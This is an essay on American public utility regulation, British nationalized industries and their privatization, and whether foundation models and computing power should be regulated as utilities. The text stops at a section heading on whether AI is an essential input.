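# Public utility regulation and nationalized industry as models for governing AI and computing power

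## How American law regulates private utilities

On March 11, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that he expected intelligence to become "a utility like electricity or water", which people would buy from his company "on a meter" (Rev transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). The comparison is now common, though the people who make it do not all mean the same thing. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman notes in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026) that it has appeared in both *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, and Reuters.

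In everyday speech, a utility is a service that customers buy by the unit and mostly stop thinking about. Altman uses the word this way. He expects every AI developer's business to come down to selling tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. American lawyers usually mean a private company that supplies an essential service, often as a local monopoly, and owes the public special duties in exchange. In much of Europe, the word long suggested a state-owned industry, as Britain's electricity industry was after 1945. The legal term "public utility" means a business, whether private or state-owned, that supplies an essential service and has special legal duties to the public.

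A meter implies none of those duties, and Altman was not asking for them. He said in the same answer that if computing power runs short, either the price will rise and AI will go to rich people, or society will make "central planning decisions" about who gets it, which he thinks almost always go badly. He proposed building enough capacity to avoid that choice. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* (2026) took the word "utility" as a hint at government support, since OpenAI's finance chief had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for its data centers (the company later retreated from the idea). That reading does not fit American electric companies well, because their money comes mainly from customers. The rules that set what those customers pay have a long history.

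### Ferries, grain and milk

English judges treated some trades as more than private business. Innkeepers, and common carriers who moved goods or passengers for the public, had to serve anyone who could pay. Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, wrote that a ferryman must run at the proper times, keep his boat in order and charge only a reasonable toll. His rule for wharves addressed monopoly more directly. A wharf owner could ordinarily charge whatever his customers agreed to, but if he owned the only wharf in the port, it was "affected with a public interest" and his charges had to be moderate. In 1810 an English court applied this rule to the London Dock Company, which had the only warehouses where importers could store wine before paying duty on it.

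The US Supreme Court relied on Hale again in *Munn v. Illinois* (opinions published by Justia). Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled all fourteen of the large grain warehouses, known as elevators, and agreed on storage rates each year. In 1871 Illinois capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days, required a license and banned discrimination between customers. Munn & Scott, who ran one of the elevators, did not get a license and kept charging the agreed rate. A court fined them $100, and they appealed, arguing that the cap deprived them of property without due process of law. They lost by seven votes to two on March 1, 1877 (case extract, Oxford University Press). Chief Justice Waite wrote that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed. Nine firms shared the business,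 but he considered a "virtual" monopoly sufficient. He added that if legislators abused the power to set prices, the remedy was at the polls. Justice Field, dissenting, called the principle "subversive of the rights of private property".

Cities were the first to regulate electricity companies. The companies needed the streets for their wires, so a city would grant one of them a franchise, a contract for a fixed number of years. Alternating current undermined this arrangement because it could be sent efficiently over long distances, which let one large plant supply many towns. Lyon and Wilson (2012) calculate in *Capture or contract?* that by 1917 a plant of the most cost-efficient size could serve about a third of the people in an average state. Within any single city, electricity had become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more.

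Massachusetts moved regulation up to the state level in 1887. According to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the usual starting date is 1907, when Wisconsin and New York passed laws creating powerful commissions. (Lyon and Wilson date New York's to 1905.) Other states copied Wisconsin's law, which let its commission fix rates, control companies' new capacity and securities issues, and keep out rivals by refusing them a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". Twenty-two more states followed between 1911 and 1915.

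In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court held that a state may control prices in any trade if it has a reasonable purpose and does not act arbitrarily. New York's Milk Control Board had fixed the store price of milk at nine cents a quart in 1933. A court convicted Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, for selling two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, which made the bread free. Nobody had a monopoly on milk. The board was trying to stop price-cutting among many sellers, which had pushed farmers' receipts below their costs, according to the opinion as published by Justia. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that there is "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest" (reprinted by Oxford University Press). Since then, legislators have mostly decided which businesses to treat as utilities, with little guidance from the Constitution.

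### The bargain and the price formula

*AI Is a Windfall for Utilities. It's Also a Political Headache* (Worland, 2025) describes the arrangement most states reached for electricity. The company receives an exclusive territory. In return, it must serve everyone there who asks and pays, and it charges prices that let it recover approved costs and earn a set return on its capital. It must also offer the same access, terms and prices to customers in similar positions, a duty called nondiscrimination.

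These terms depend on one another. A company that must serve remote farms as well as apartment blocks would struggle if rivals could take only the apartment blocks. But without rivals, it could charge whatever it liked unless regulators limited its rates. Nondiscrimination still allows different prices for different customers. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) explains that utilities have traditionally sold their cheapest power to large industrial users, such as smelters, because their steady demand helped justify building power plants.

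Prices come out of a hearing called a rate case. The company presents its costs, consumer advocates dispute them, and the commissioners decide which of them were prudent. They then apply a formula:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (permitted return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of a plant or a line over its working life. The rate base is the value of the capital the company has invested and not yet depreciated, and the permitted return pays the lenders and shareholders who supplied that capital.

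A hypothetical company has operating costs of $200 million a year, depreciation of $40 million and a rate base of $1 billion, on which the commission permits a return of 8%. The return is $80 million, so the company may collect $320 million a year. If it sells 4 billion units of electricity, the average price is 8 cents a unit.

The 8% return is the hard number to choose. The Supreme Court's standard is a return "commensurate with returns on investments in other enterprises having corresponding risks". Phenomenal World objects that commissions apply this standard generously, since few other enterprises have captive customers and no competition. Commissions currently authorize a return of around 9.7% for shareholders in private utilities, while the federal government borrows at about 5%.

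The formula also determines who pays for mistakes. Suppose the invented company built for 4 billion units and its customers want only 3.2 billion. If none of its costs fall, the commission must raise the price to 10 cents to collect the same $320 million, so the remaining customers pay for the unused capacity. A commission can shift that risk by contract. AEP Ohio, an electric company, forecast about 30 gigawatts of new demand from data centers and later cut the figure to about 13. Under a tariff approved in 2025, large data centers there must sign twelve-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, according to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*.

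### Why a regulated firm may build too much

The formula lets a utility recover its operating costs with no markup. If the hypothetical company cuts $10 million from its wage bill, it keeps the savings until the next rate case, when the commission lowers the price to 7.75 cents and passes the savings to customers. The company does, however, earn a return on its capital.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated firm may choose equipment over a cheaper alternative when its permitted return is higher than its cost of capital. Suppose the invented company raises money at 7% and earns 8%. Every extra $100 million in the rate base then adds $1 million a year to its profit. Suppose also that it can either spend $100 million on new equipment or pay a contractor $9 million a year for the same result. The equipment costs $11 million a year at first, because depreciation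 is $4 million and capital costs $7 million, so the contractor is cheaper. But the contractor's fee adds nothing to profit, so the company prefers the equipment. Its customers then pay $12 million a year at first, which covers depreciation and the 8% return, instead of $9 million.

How often companies do this is less certain than the arithmetic. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, lists four studies from the 1970s that found too much capital in electric utilities. It also gives the main objection, which the economist Paul Joskow raised in 1974. Averch and Johnson assumed that regulators constantly adjust prices to hold the return at its permitted level, but Joskow argued that real commissioners care more about the price on the bill. If they leave a price alone for years, a company profits by cutting any cost, including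 capital. Some excess capital may also be worth having, because the bias toward building helped pay for universal electrification, as Knowledge Problem points out, though it now steers companies away from software that would get more out of the existing wires.

### Did regulation lower prices or costs?

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested whether commissions kept electricity prices down, which economists had mostly assumed and nobody had checked. They used figures from the early 1920s, when about a third of the states still had no state regulation of electricity, and compared prices across states, adjusting for incomes, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices were less than 5% lower in regulated states, a difference too small and uncertain to mean much. They concluded that regulators had little to do because customers and capital could move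 elsewhere easily enough.

The figure was wrong. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, reran the regressions on the original data and described the errors in Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which shrank the estimated effect tenfold, and had used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank it by a further factor of 2.3. With both errors corrected, regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The estimate was still statistically weak, so it does not prove that commissions worked, but the correction removes a famous piece of evidence that they failed.

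A more serious problem is that states without a commission still had city franchises, so Stigler and Friedland were comparing one kind of regulation with another. Gregg Jarrell made this point in 1978 and tracked prices over time. He found that states that set up commissions early had started with lower electricity prices, which then fell more slowly than prices elsewhere.

There is better evidence about how regulation affects costs than about how it affects prices. In the late 1990s, 23 states and the District of Columbia passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, so that power plants would earn their revenue by competing in wholesale markets instead of through the price formula. *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) used this change to test whether regulated companies had already been keeping costs to a minimum. If they had, competition should have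 had no effect on costs at existing plants.

A study used annual records of large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999 to measure how much labor and other input each plant used for a given output. It compared private plants in restructuring states with private plants in states that kept the old system, and with plants owned by governments and cooperatives, which the reforms mostly left alone. Plants facing restructuring cut their labor and other nonfuel expenses by 3 to 5% relative to the other private plants, and by 6 to 12% relative to the public and cooperative ones.

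So regulated monopoly had left some room to improve efficiency, though not much. The larger number shows that public plants improved least in those years. It doesn't show that they were less efficient to begin with, because Fabrizio and colleagues compared changes over time after removing any fixed differences between plants. They call the literature on that older question "quite mixed". They also didn't measure how restructuring affects investment in new plants, where they expected the biggest savings.

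Customers may not have benefited from the lower operating costs at all. Households in deregulated states pay 6% more for electricity than those in regulated ones, according to Phenomenal World, which favors public planning of the grid. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of regulation, because the states that deregulated tended to be those where power was already expensive. Still, when wholesale competition is weak, sellers can easily keep savings of a few percent in operating costs instead of passing them on to customers.

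### Insull and the question of capture

Samuel Insull, who had worked for Thomas Edison and later built an electricity empire, campaigned for state regulation. Around 1900, many cities were considering owning their electric companies, and the industry promoted state commissions to prevent this. "The obligations of monopoly must be accepted," Insull wrote in 1910. His campaign is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation is protection for customers.

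In 1971 Stigler developed a theory from such cases. He argued that regulation normally serves the regulated firms instead of the public, which economists came to call regulatory capture. For the invented company, an extra percentage point of return on its rate base is worth $10 million a year. If it has a million customers, that point costs each of them $10. The company will hire lawyers and accountants to argue for its $10 million, but hardly any customer will read a rate filing to save $10. Peltzman and Gary Becker later extended the theory, arguing that politicians also have to satisfy other groups, including voters, and Stigler came to accept that regulators serve more than one group.

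Sitaraman replies that preventing monopoly abuse was only one aim of utility law. Legislators also wanted companies to build networks quickly, keep service reliable and avoid ruinous competition, all of which can benefit both a company and its customers. Suppose that a secure franchise makes investors willing to lend to the invented company at 7% instead of 8%, and that the commission lowers the permitted return to match. The company can raise money more easily, and customers save $10 million a year, or a quarter of a cent per unit. A rule that benefits a firm is therefore weak evidence that the firm has captured its regulator.

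The two accounts predict different effects on investment, and Lyon and Wilson tested them. Building a power plant under a city franchise was risky, since officials could demand bribes or force rates down once it was built. If state commissions offered investors a more trustworthy contract, companies should have built more under them. Companies that had captured their commissions should instead have charged more, sold less and needed fewer plants. (This is consistent with Averch and Johnson's model, in which a firm also builds less as its permitted return rises, because the higher price reduces demand.) Using census figures for 1902 to 1937, Lyon and Wilson found that companies invested substantially less after a state took over regulation from its cities. The evidence on the early commissions therefore leans toward capture, though Peltzman's corrected estimate is weak evidence against it.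 It does not show how either system compared with unregulated monopoly, because there were few unregulated monopolies to observe.

Insull's downfall had more to do with the limits of state commissioners' authority than with their friendliness. He and others had put utilities under pyramids of holding companies, which escaped the states' jurisdiction and shifted the risk to small investors. The biggest collapsed in the Depression, and Insull fled to Europe to avoid charges of larceny and embezzlement. In 1935 Congress broke up the holding companies and added federal regulation of the industry.

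Municipal ownership, which he had feared, survived on a modest scale. Publicly owned utilities charged households less than private ones in every year from 2000 to 2024. Over that period, the private companies' average rate rose from 8.53 to 16.50 cents per kilowatt-hour. Economists dispute how much of the gap comes from the overbuilding that Averch and Johnson described. Worland reports that at the start of 2025, more than ten American communities were considering taking over their local utility.

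## State ownership in Britain after 1945

Municipal ownership went much further in Britain. Local councils supplied water and gas in many towns during the nineteenth century and later ran many of the electricity works, while private companies served other areas. *Seeking a Premier-League Economy* (Green and Haskel, 2004) likens this mixture to the present American one. The Labour government elected in July 1945 replaced most of this mixture with national ownership. Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, told the House of Commons on November 19 that coal would come first (Hansard, 1945). Electricity, gas, railways, canals and long-distance road haulage were to follow, but shipping would stay private, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

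| Industry | Act of Parliament | State takes over | Utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 1946 | March 1946 | No |
| Civil aviation | 1946 | August 1946 | Borderline |
| Coal | 1946 | January 1947 | No |
| Railways | 1947 | January 1948 | Yes |
| Electricity | 1947 | April 1948 | Yes |
| Gas | 1948 | May 1949 | Yes |
| Iron and steel | 1949 | February 1951 | No |

Railway companies had long been common carriers whose charges the state controlled, so they fit the legal definition of a utility, although Green and Haskel do not count the railways as one. Airlines are harder to classify, since few people in 1946 depended on them. The state already owned the largest one, the British Overseas Airways Corporation, and the 1946 Act added corporations for European and South American routes.

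The reasons for nationalization differed by industry. Electricity and gas had too many small suppliers. The railways were losing traffic to the roads and had gone without investment during the war. Coal had hundreds of owners and a long history of bitter strikes. Labour also saw coal and steel as the "commanding heights" of the economy because so many other industries depended on them. The Bank of England already worked closely with the Treasury, and nationalization formalized the government's authority over it.

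Economists' usual argument for public ownership applies to only some of the industries on this list. A private monopolist makes more money by selling less at a higher price, so a state owner that isn't trying to maximize profit can serve more people. Green and Haskel point out that the argument is much weaker for an industry without market power, and that a regulator could in principle order a private monopolist to expand. Conservative policy divided the industries in a similar way, returning most of the steel and road haulage businesses to private owners in the 1950s (Labour renationalized steel in 1967) but leaving gas, electricity and the railways in state hands for more than thirty years.

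### The public corporation

As transport minister from 1929 to 1931, Morrison had prepared a bill to put London's buses, trams and underground trains under one public body. He defended the idea in his 1933 book, *Socialisation and Transport*. He wanted the buses run by a public corporation, a state-owned body with its own board, rather than by civil servants. The government had first used this model for the BBC in 1927.

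An Act of Parliament created each corporation and listed its duties. A minister appointed the board and could remove its members. The board ran the business, and Morrison wanted its members to think of themselves as "the high custodians of the public interest". Workers had no right to a share of control. When an MP asked in February 1946 about co-partnership between workers and management, the prime minister answered that the government planned a national board for each industry and that the legislation would not prescribe any such scheme (Hansard, 1946).

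Ministers could give a corporation's board general directions in the national interest, for which they answered to Parliament. They could also veto large investments, and the Treasury had to approve borrowing. Otherwise the corporation was meant to behave like a business. According to *Nationalized Industries and Services*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, its revenue did not pass through the Treasury, and MPs could question a minister about the corporation only on matters of major public interest. *The Nationalized Industries* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) adds that corporations controlled their own reserves and could usually issue stock.

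Former shareholders received government-backed stock that paid fixed interest, in place of shares with variable dividends. Railway shareholders were to get about £22.5 million a year, according to Socialist Standard's *The Nationalisation of the Railways*, an article by socialists who thought the change did little for workers. This was less than the shareholders had been earning, but competition from the roads could not reduce it. For steel, the government offered £300 million, based on the shares' stock exchange prices. According to Socialist Standard's *Nationalisation of Iron and Steel*, newspapers called this a swindle because they valued the assets at £600 million or more. Both figures could be reasonable estimates, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and an old steelworks may earn much less than its replacement cost would suggest.

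Most of the Acts required the corporation to break even, "taking one year with another". It could lose money in a bad year if it made up the loss in good ones. Its prices therefore had to cover operating costs, depreciation and the interest on its stock. American commissions use a similar formula for private utilities, but include a profit for shareholders.

The electricity industry illustrates why the government wanted single ownership. A municipal electricity works could not expand beyond the town boundary. Private companies could have grown larger but in practice were smaller than the municipal works, and since 1882 councils had had the right to buy them out after a fixed period. In 1926 the government created a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid and coordinate the power stations, which kept their separate owners. The 1947 Act then bought out the companies, transferred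 the municipal works to the state, and created a British Electricity Authority to generate power and area boards to sell it.

A second reorganization, in 1958, gave generation and transmission in England and Wales to the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB). It sold power in bulk to twelve area boards, which distributed it to homes and businesses. The area boards had 22.2 million customers by 1989, according to Domah and Pollitt's *The Restructuring and Privatisation of the Electricity Distribution and Supply Businesses* (2000). The CEGB had almost no competitors and no independent regulator. Customers who thought their electricity was too expensive could only appeal to the board, the minister or Parliament.

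### Targets on paper

The duty to break even turned out to be too weak. Deficits were common, and a corporation that only just covered its costs had to borrow for nearly everything it built. In 1961 the government introduced target rates of return in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy. The chancellor later explained that the industries should cover the full cost of their services and make "an adequate contribution" toward new capital (Hansard, 1963).

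A monopoly could meet its return target by raising prices or cutting worthwhile services, so a second White Paper, in 1967, added rules for prices and investment. Prices were to follow marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. For electricity, that cost is high on a winter evening, when extra demand eventually requires another power station, and low at night, when it requires only more fuel. The Central Electricity Generating Board based its bulk tariff on this principle.

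State industries had to assess new investments using a test discount rate of 8% after inflation. Suppose a new power station costs £100 million and lasts forty years. At 8%, it must produce benefits of about £8.4 million a year to be worth building, compared with £4.3 million at 3%. The 8% rate was meant to stop state industries from spending capital on projects that a private firm would reject.

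These rules could conflict with the financial target. If the CEGB had built too many stations, another unit of electricity would cost little more than the fuel to generate it, and a price set at that level would not cover the cost of building the stations. The government intended the targets to be compatible with the pricing rule, but someone still had to decide what to do when they conflicted.

A third White Paper, in 1978, put more weight on finances. It set a required return of 5% after inflation on each industry's new investment as a whole, and ministers also had to set targets for productivity and service. According to Green and Haskel, the government had by then recognized that productivity in the industries was typically well below that of comparable foreign enterprises.

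### What ministers did instead

Ministers hardly ever used their formal power of direction. Tutton's *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK* (2019) explains that they preferred to influence boards informally, because they had to defend a formal direction in Parliament but not a private conversation. Morrison had worried about this in 1933, when he wrote that a "mischievous and not too competent minister" could easily ruin a business.

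Ministers intervened most obviously in prices. In the early 1970s the government made many corporations hold down their prices to fight inflation, and they ran up heavy losses. A corporation that breaks even on £1 billion of revenue would lose £50 million a year if its costs rose by 10% and the minister let it raise prices by only 5%. Cheap electricity also encourages people to use more of it, so holding down its price can make a new power station look necessary when it isn't. In January 1972 a Treasury minister told Parliament that talks with the industries' chairmen about the financial effects of price restraint were "continuing" (Hansard, 1972). In 1979 ministers were still assuring the chairmen that price limits should not leave them without the revenue to meet their financial targets, unless they could make up the difference by cutting costs (Hansard, 1979).

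Ministers also steered purchases and investment. The CEGB had to burn British coal to protect the mines. In 1990–91, the fuel for a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about £23 with British coal and £14 with imported fuel, according to the appendix to a later study of the board by Newbery and Pollitt. John Moore, a Conservative minister who helped sell the industries, said that politicians would order a factory built where voters needed jobs, or refuse to close one that lost money. Moore was defending his own policy, but critics of nationalization weren't the only people who thought the system was failing.

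In November 1976 the National Economic Development Office (NEDO), a public body that brought together government, employers and unions, published a study requested by the government. The study found confusion and a lack of trust between the industries' managers and those responsible for the industries in government, the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported. It also found no framework for agreeing on long-term objectives and no effective way to measure performance or judge managers, although the White Papers had been written to settle such questions.

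NEDO proposed a Policy Council for each industry, which would sit between the minister and the board and agree on objectives, strategy and the criteria for judging success. Ministers could still overrule the council in extreme circumstances, but they would have to publish their directions, according to Commercial Motor's *State transport needs re-think*. This would have made informal pressure harder to hide, but the government rejected the idea.

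### How well did the industries perform?

The economist Richard Pryke judged the first two decades of nationalization favorably in *Public Enterprise in Practice* (1971), but he was much more critical ten years later in *The Nationalised Industries*. Green and Haskel list the later book as one of the first authoritative studies to document low efficiency in public enterprises. It covered eight of them, including coal, rail, steel, gas and electricity, and found that their total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor, capital and other inputs) had grown more slowly than the whole economy's. Neither book compared each industry with a private equivalent, because none existed in Britain.

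Other figures show a smaller gap. *A survey of the liberalisation of public enterprises in the UK* (Pollitt, 1999) reports estimates by the economic historian Robert Millward. From 1951 to 1973, output per worker grew by 2.7% a year in public enterprises and 3% in private manufacturing. From 1973 to 1985, the rates were 2.1% and 2.3%. The public enterprises did slightly better than manufacturing on total factor productivity.

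Britain's level of productivity was less impressive. In 1982 output per worker in American electricity and gas was 3.5 times the British figure, and in manufacturing it was 2.8 times. British utilities were therefore further behind than British factories, but the factories, which were mostly private, were far behind too. American coal mines produced nine times as much per worker as British ones, though geology probably explains part of that.

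Performance under state ownership also varied widely between industries. Green and Haskel calculate that in the 1970s total factor productivity rose by 8.2% a year at British Gas, which was converting the country to natural gas, and fell by 5% a year at British Steel. It is hard to attribute both the rise and the fall to state ownership.

### Selling the generating board

State-owned firms produced about 12% of Britain's GDP in 1979 and about 2% in 1997. The Conservatives under Margaret Thatcher had not planned to sell the utilities when they took office. But British Telecom needed heavy investment, and Treasury rules counted its borrowing as public borrowing, which the government had promised to reduce. Selling the company in 1984 removed its borrowing from the public total, and the sale was popular with people who bought the shares. Gas followed in 1986, water in England and Wales in 1989,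 electricity in 1990 and 1991, and the railways between 1994 and 1997.

The government sold British Gas as a single monopoly, but it broke up the CEGB before privatizing electricity. National Power and PowerGen took over the coal, oil and gas power stations, Nuclear Electric, which stayed in state ownership, took over the nuclear ones, and a separate National Grid company took over the transmission lines. Generators then had to bid every day to supply a wholesale market.

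Newbery and Pollitt (1997), in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB*, asked whether the reform had been worthwhile. They combined the new companies' accounts to compare them with the old board's, and projected costs to 2010. They then estimated what the CEGB would have spent if it had survived, using two scenarios. In the one less favorable to the board, it kept relying on British coal and built more nuclear stations. In the other, it imported more coal and built fewer nuclear stations. Their central estimate was that the reform had cut costs permanently by 5% a year, equivalent to an extra 40% return on the assets. Most of the benefit came from more efficient generators, the move away from nuclear power and lower emissions. The main costs were more expensive electricity from France, the reorganization itself and gas plants that companies built earlier than necessary.

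Newbery and Pollitt found that consumers and the government lost, while producers gained more than the total cost savings. If costs fall by £5 and prices rise by £1, for example, the producer is £6 better off. National Power and PowerGen dominated the market and could keep prices up. Newbery and Pollitt also wrote in a World Bank note, *The Restructuring and Privatization of the U.K. Electricity Supply* (1997), that about a quarter of the net gains left the country. The government's loss is less certain than the producers' gain, because Domah and Pollitt counted taxpayers among the winners when they summarized the same study three years later.

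Two cases in Newbery's *Issues and options for restructuring electricity supply industries* (2002) suggest that competition did more to cut costs than the change of owner. Scotland sold its two electricity companies without breaking them up. Its prices went from 10% below England's in 1990 to about 5% above them by the end of the decade, and the cost of reorganizing used up the small efficiency gains. Nuclear Electric, which was still owned by the state but now had to compete, raised its productivity dramatically, as the private generators did.

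In *Ownership and competition*, Triebs and Pollitt (2015) found a larger role for privatization. They used records of individual British power stations from 1981 to 2004, with publicly owned American plants as the comparison group. Because managers may react before a reform or long after it, they estimated from the data when productivity changed instead of assuming the official date. Labor productivity rose by about 50% at privatization. Fuel productivity did not change then, probably because the Central Electricity Generating Board's engineers had always cared about it. It rose by up to 15% in the late 1990s, when the regulator made the big generators sell some of their plants.

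A 50% gain is far more than the few percent that American researchers found when private utilities faced competition. Triebs and Pollitt think the gain is too large to come from better incentives alone. They also credit weaker unions and the end of political interference in how the plants were run. But the breakup came only a year before the sale, so their method cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Their sample also did not include Nuclear Electric, which would have been the best case for distinguishing them.

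Simple before-and-after comparisons are a much less reliable way to measure the effects of privatization. Total factor productivity at British Coal grew by 9% a year between 1986–87 and 1993–94, before its sale. British Steel improved faster in its last decade under state ownership than in its first decade as a private company. A study that measures from the day of the sale would miss these gains, while one that measures from ten years earlier would credit them to privatization. Privatization may deserve that credit, since managers who expect a sale have a reason to close plants that a minister would otherwise protect. Green and Haskel doubt that statistics can settle the question.

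Measured labor productivity also rises when a firm replaces its employees with contractors. Falling electricity prices are no more reliable as evidence that privatization worked, though they are commonly cited, because fuel got cheaper in the same years. *A Counterfactual Price Analysis of British Electricity Privatisation* makes this objection and instead compares prices with what the industry might have charged if it had stayed public.

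Garbage collection provides a better experiment, because some British councils put the work out to bid and others did not. A 1986 study of 305 local authorities, described by Green and Haskel, found that costs were 22% lower where a private contractor had won the bidding and 17% lower where the council's own workers had, compared with councils that did not seek bids. The difference between the two savings was not statistically significant. But after bidding became compulsory, councils that kept the work in-house saved only about 10%, against 20% with private contractors, possibly because some councils favored their own staff.

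### The regulators who followed

State ownership let Britain combine hundreds of small electricity systems into one, and it kept monopoly profits from going to private owners. It did not settle what electricity should cost, how many power stations to build or how good the service should be. Privatization did not settle those questions either, so each privatized utility needed a regulator.

The government wanted to avoid American rate-of-return regulation, which it thought gave companies too little reason to cut costs. The economist Stephen Littlechild proposed a price cap instead. British Telecom's average price for a set of services could rise each year by no more than inflation minus 3 percentage points, so if inflation was 5%, the limit was 2%. The company kept whatever it saved by cutting costs faster than the cap required. Littlechild expected competition to make the cap unnecessary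 within a few years, but it mostly did not, and regulators had to reset the cap every four or five years. Doing that sensibly required examining the company's costs, investment and profits, which moved the system back toward the American one.

The first price caps were often generous. The caps on local electricity distribution allowed charges to rise by up to 2.5% a year above inflation, and profits grew so much that the regulator ordered large cuts in charges from 1995. In 1997 a new Labour government took £5.2 billion from the privatized utilities in a one-time windfall tax. Service quality needed rules as well. In 1987 nearly a quarter of British Telecom's pay phones did not work. Pollitt notes that the company had a legal duty to provide pay phones but not to keep them working.

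Tutton sees the new regulators as a version of the buffer that NEDO wanted in 1976. Ministers set the regulators' duties by law and then mostly left them alone, at least in the early years. Pressure returned in the mid-2000s, when the government wanted more renewable electricity, which was then expensive, but the energy regulator saw its main job as protecting customers. The government was reluctant to admit that its policy would raise bills. In 2010 Parliament changed the regulator's duties to include cutting carbon emissions, which at least made the choice public.

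Private ownership has since retreated on the railways. Railtrack, which owned the tracks, went into administration in 2001 after a fatal crash exposed a maintenance backlog, and a company without shareholders replaced it. Under a 2024 Act, the government is also taking over passenger train services as private operators' contracts end, beginning with South Western Railway in May 2025. The government has left the water companies in private hands but has chosen to replace their regulator. The Independent Water Commission's final report, published in July 2025, recommended abolishing Ofwat, which had set the companies' prices since their sale, and giving its work to a new regulator with wider powers. The government accepted that proposal.

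## Whether foundation models and computing power qualify as utilities

Disagreement over regulating AI as a utility begins with whether it is one, a question Britain's government did not have to settle about water before choosing to replace that industry's regulator. *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022) gives the fullest American account of what makes a business a utility. It is a casebook by the law professors Morgan Ricks, Ganesh Sitaraman, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, who call their field NPU law after its title.

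Sitaraman restated the test in October 2026. A utility is usually an input into many other activities, as a railroad is for farmers and factories. It usually sells a service rather than a good, and because customers cannot buy a service second-hand, they depend on the provider's willingness to keep supplying them. Finally, competition works poorly in its market. One or a few firms may be able to supply everyone efficiently, or the service may become more valuable as more people join it (a network effect). Customers may be captive because only one supplier is within reach or switching would cost too much. Or firms may need to connect with one another, as national postal services do.

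A business does not have to meet all of these conditions. Sitaraman compares the test to spotting a family resemblance and says it was never a checklist. American officials reasoned by analogy, and at various times treated slaughterhouses, insurers and even blacksmiths as utilities.

The casebook's definitions may be too loose to exclude much. It defines a utility as a provider of essential, general-purpose services more or less continuously, and a network as a system of links and nodes. Macey and Lakier, in *What Are Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, point out that these definitions also fit food distribution, healthcare and insurance, none of which the casebook covers. They suspect that politics sets the boundary. "NPU" may then be only a name for a set of regulatory tools, whose merits depend on the details of each industry.

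The competition condition answers part of this objection. Food retailing fails it because most shoppers can choose between grocers, though the only hospital in a rural county would pass. But the test sets no threshold, so it cannot settle disputed cases, and American legislators have not needed such a test to regulate prices since *Nebbia*. The test is more useful for identifying AI companies that have the kind of power over customers that utility law was meant to limit.

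### The computer utility

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's centennial in 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy said that "computing may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) cites his remark as an early example of the comparison people now make between cloud computing and utilities.

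McCarthy was promoting time-sharing, in which many people used one large computer through terminals. Large machines were much better value at the time. According to a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law, a computer that cost twice as much did four times the work. If that had stayed true, one huge machine could have served a region more cheaply than several small ones.

Time-sharing companies reached their customers over telephone lines, most of which belonged to AT&T, a regulated monopoly. In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. The FCC asked whether to regulate data processing and how to stop telephone companies from favoring their own data-processing businesses over rivals that needed the same lines.

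In 1971 the FCC left data processing unregulated because many companies were competing to sell it. Larger telephone companies could enter the business only through separate subsidiaries, and a 1956 antitrust settlement already kept AT&T out. A second decision, in 1980, kept "basic" transmission under regulation but left "enhanced" services, which processed the data, unregulated. Companies that owned the lines had to sell transmission to rivals on the same terms they gave themselves. From 1986 the FCC let telephone companies drop the separate subsidiaries if they followed rules on equal access.

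Grosch's law stopped holding when microprocessors made small computers better value than large ones, and customers bought their own. If the FCC had set prices for time-sharing in 1966, it would have been regulating a business that was about to shrink. The duties it did impose on telephone companies remained useful because data-processing firms still needed phone lines, whatever computers they used.

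### The AI stack

AI also consists of businesses that depend on one another. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the application sends it to a model. The model runs in a cloud company's data center, on chips that a second company designed and a third made. Narechania and Sitaraman divide this supply chain, called the AI stack, into four layers. Most of the market share figures below come from their work.

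| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture), ASML (machines for making the smallest chips) | Nvidia 80–95% of AI chips in 2023; TSMC 58.5% of contract chipmaking in 2022; ASML has no rival |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Amazon over 30% and Microsoft nearly 20% in 2021 |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Three or four companies at the frontier in 2026, many close behind |
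| Applications | Thousands of companies | Low |

The market-share figures for chips and cloud are several years old, but the ranking of the layers by concentration has not changed. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute most of the case for treating AI as a utility, but they agree that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated than models. They add that AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to take business from Nvidia.

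The case for calling AI a utility depends on three premises: AI is an essential input, competition cannot restrain its suppliers, and the industry is stable enough for a regulator to write rules in advance.

### Is AI an essential input?

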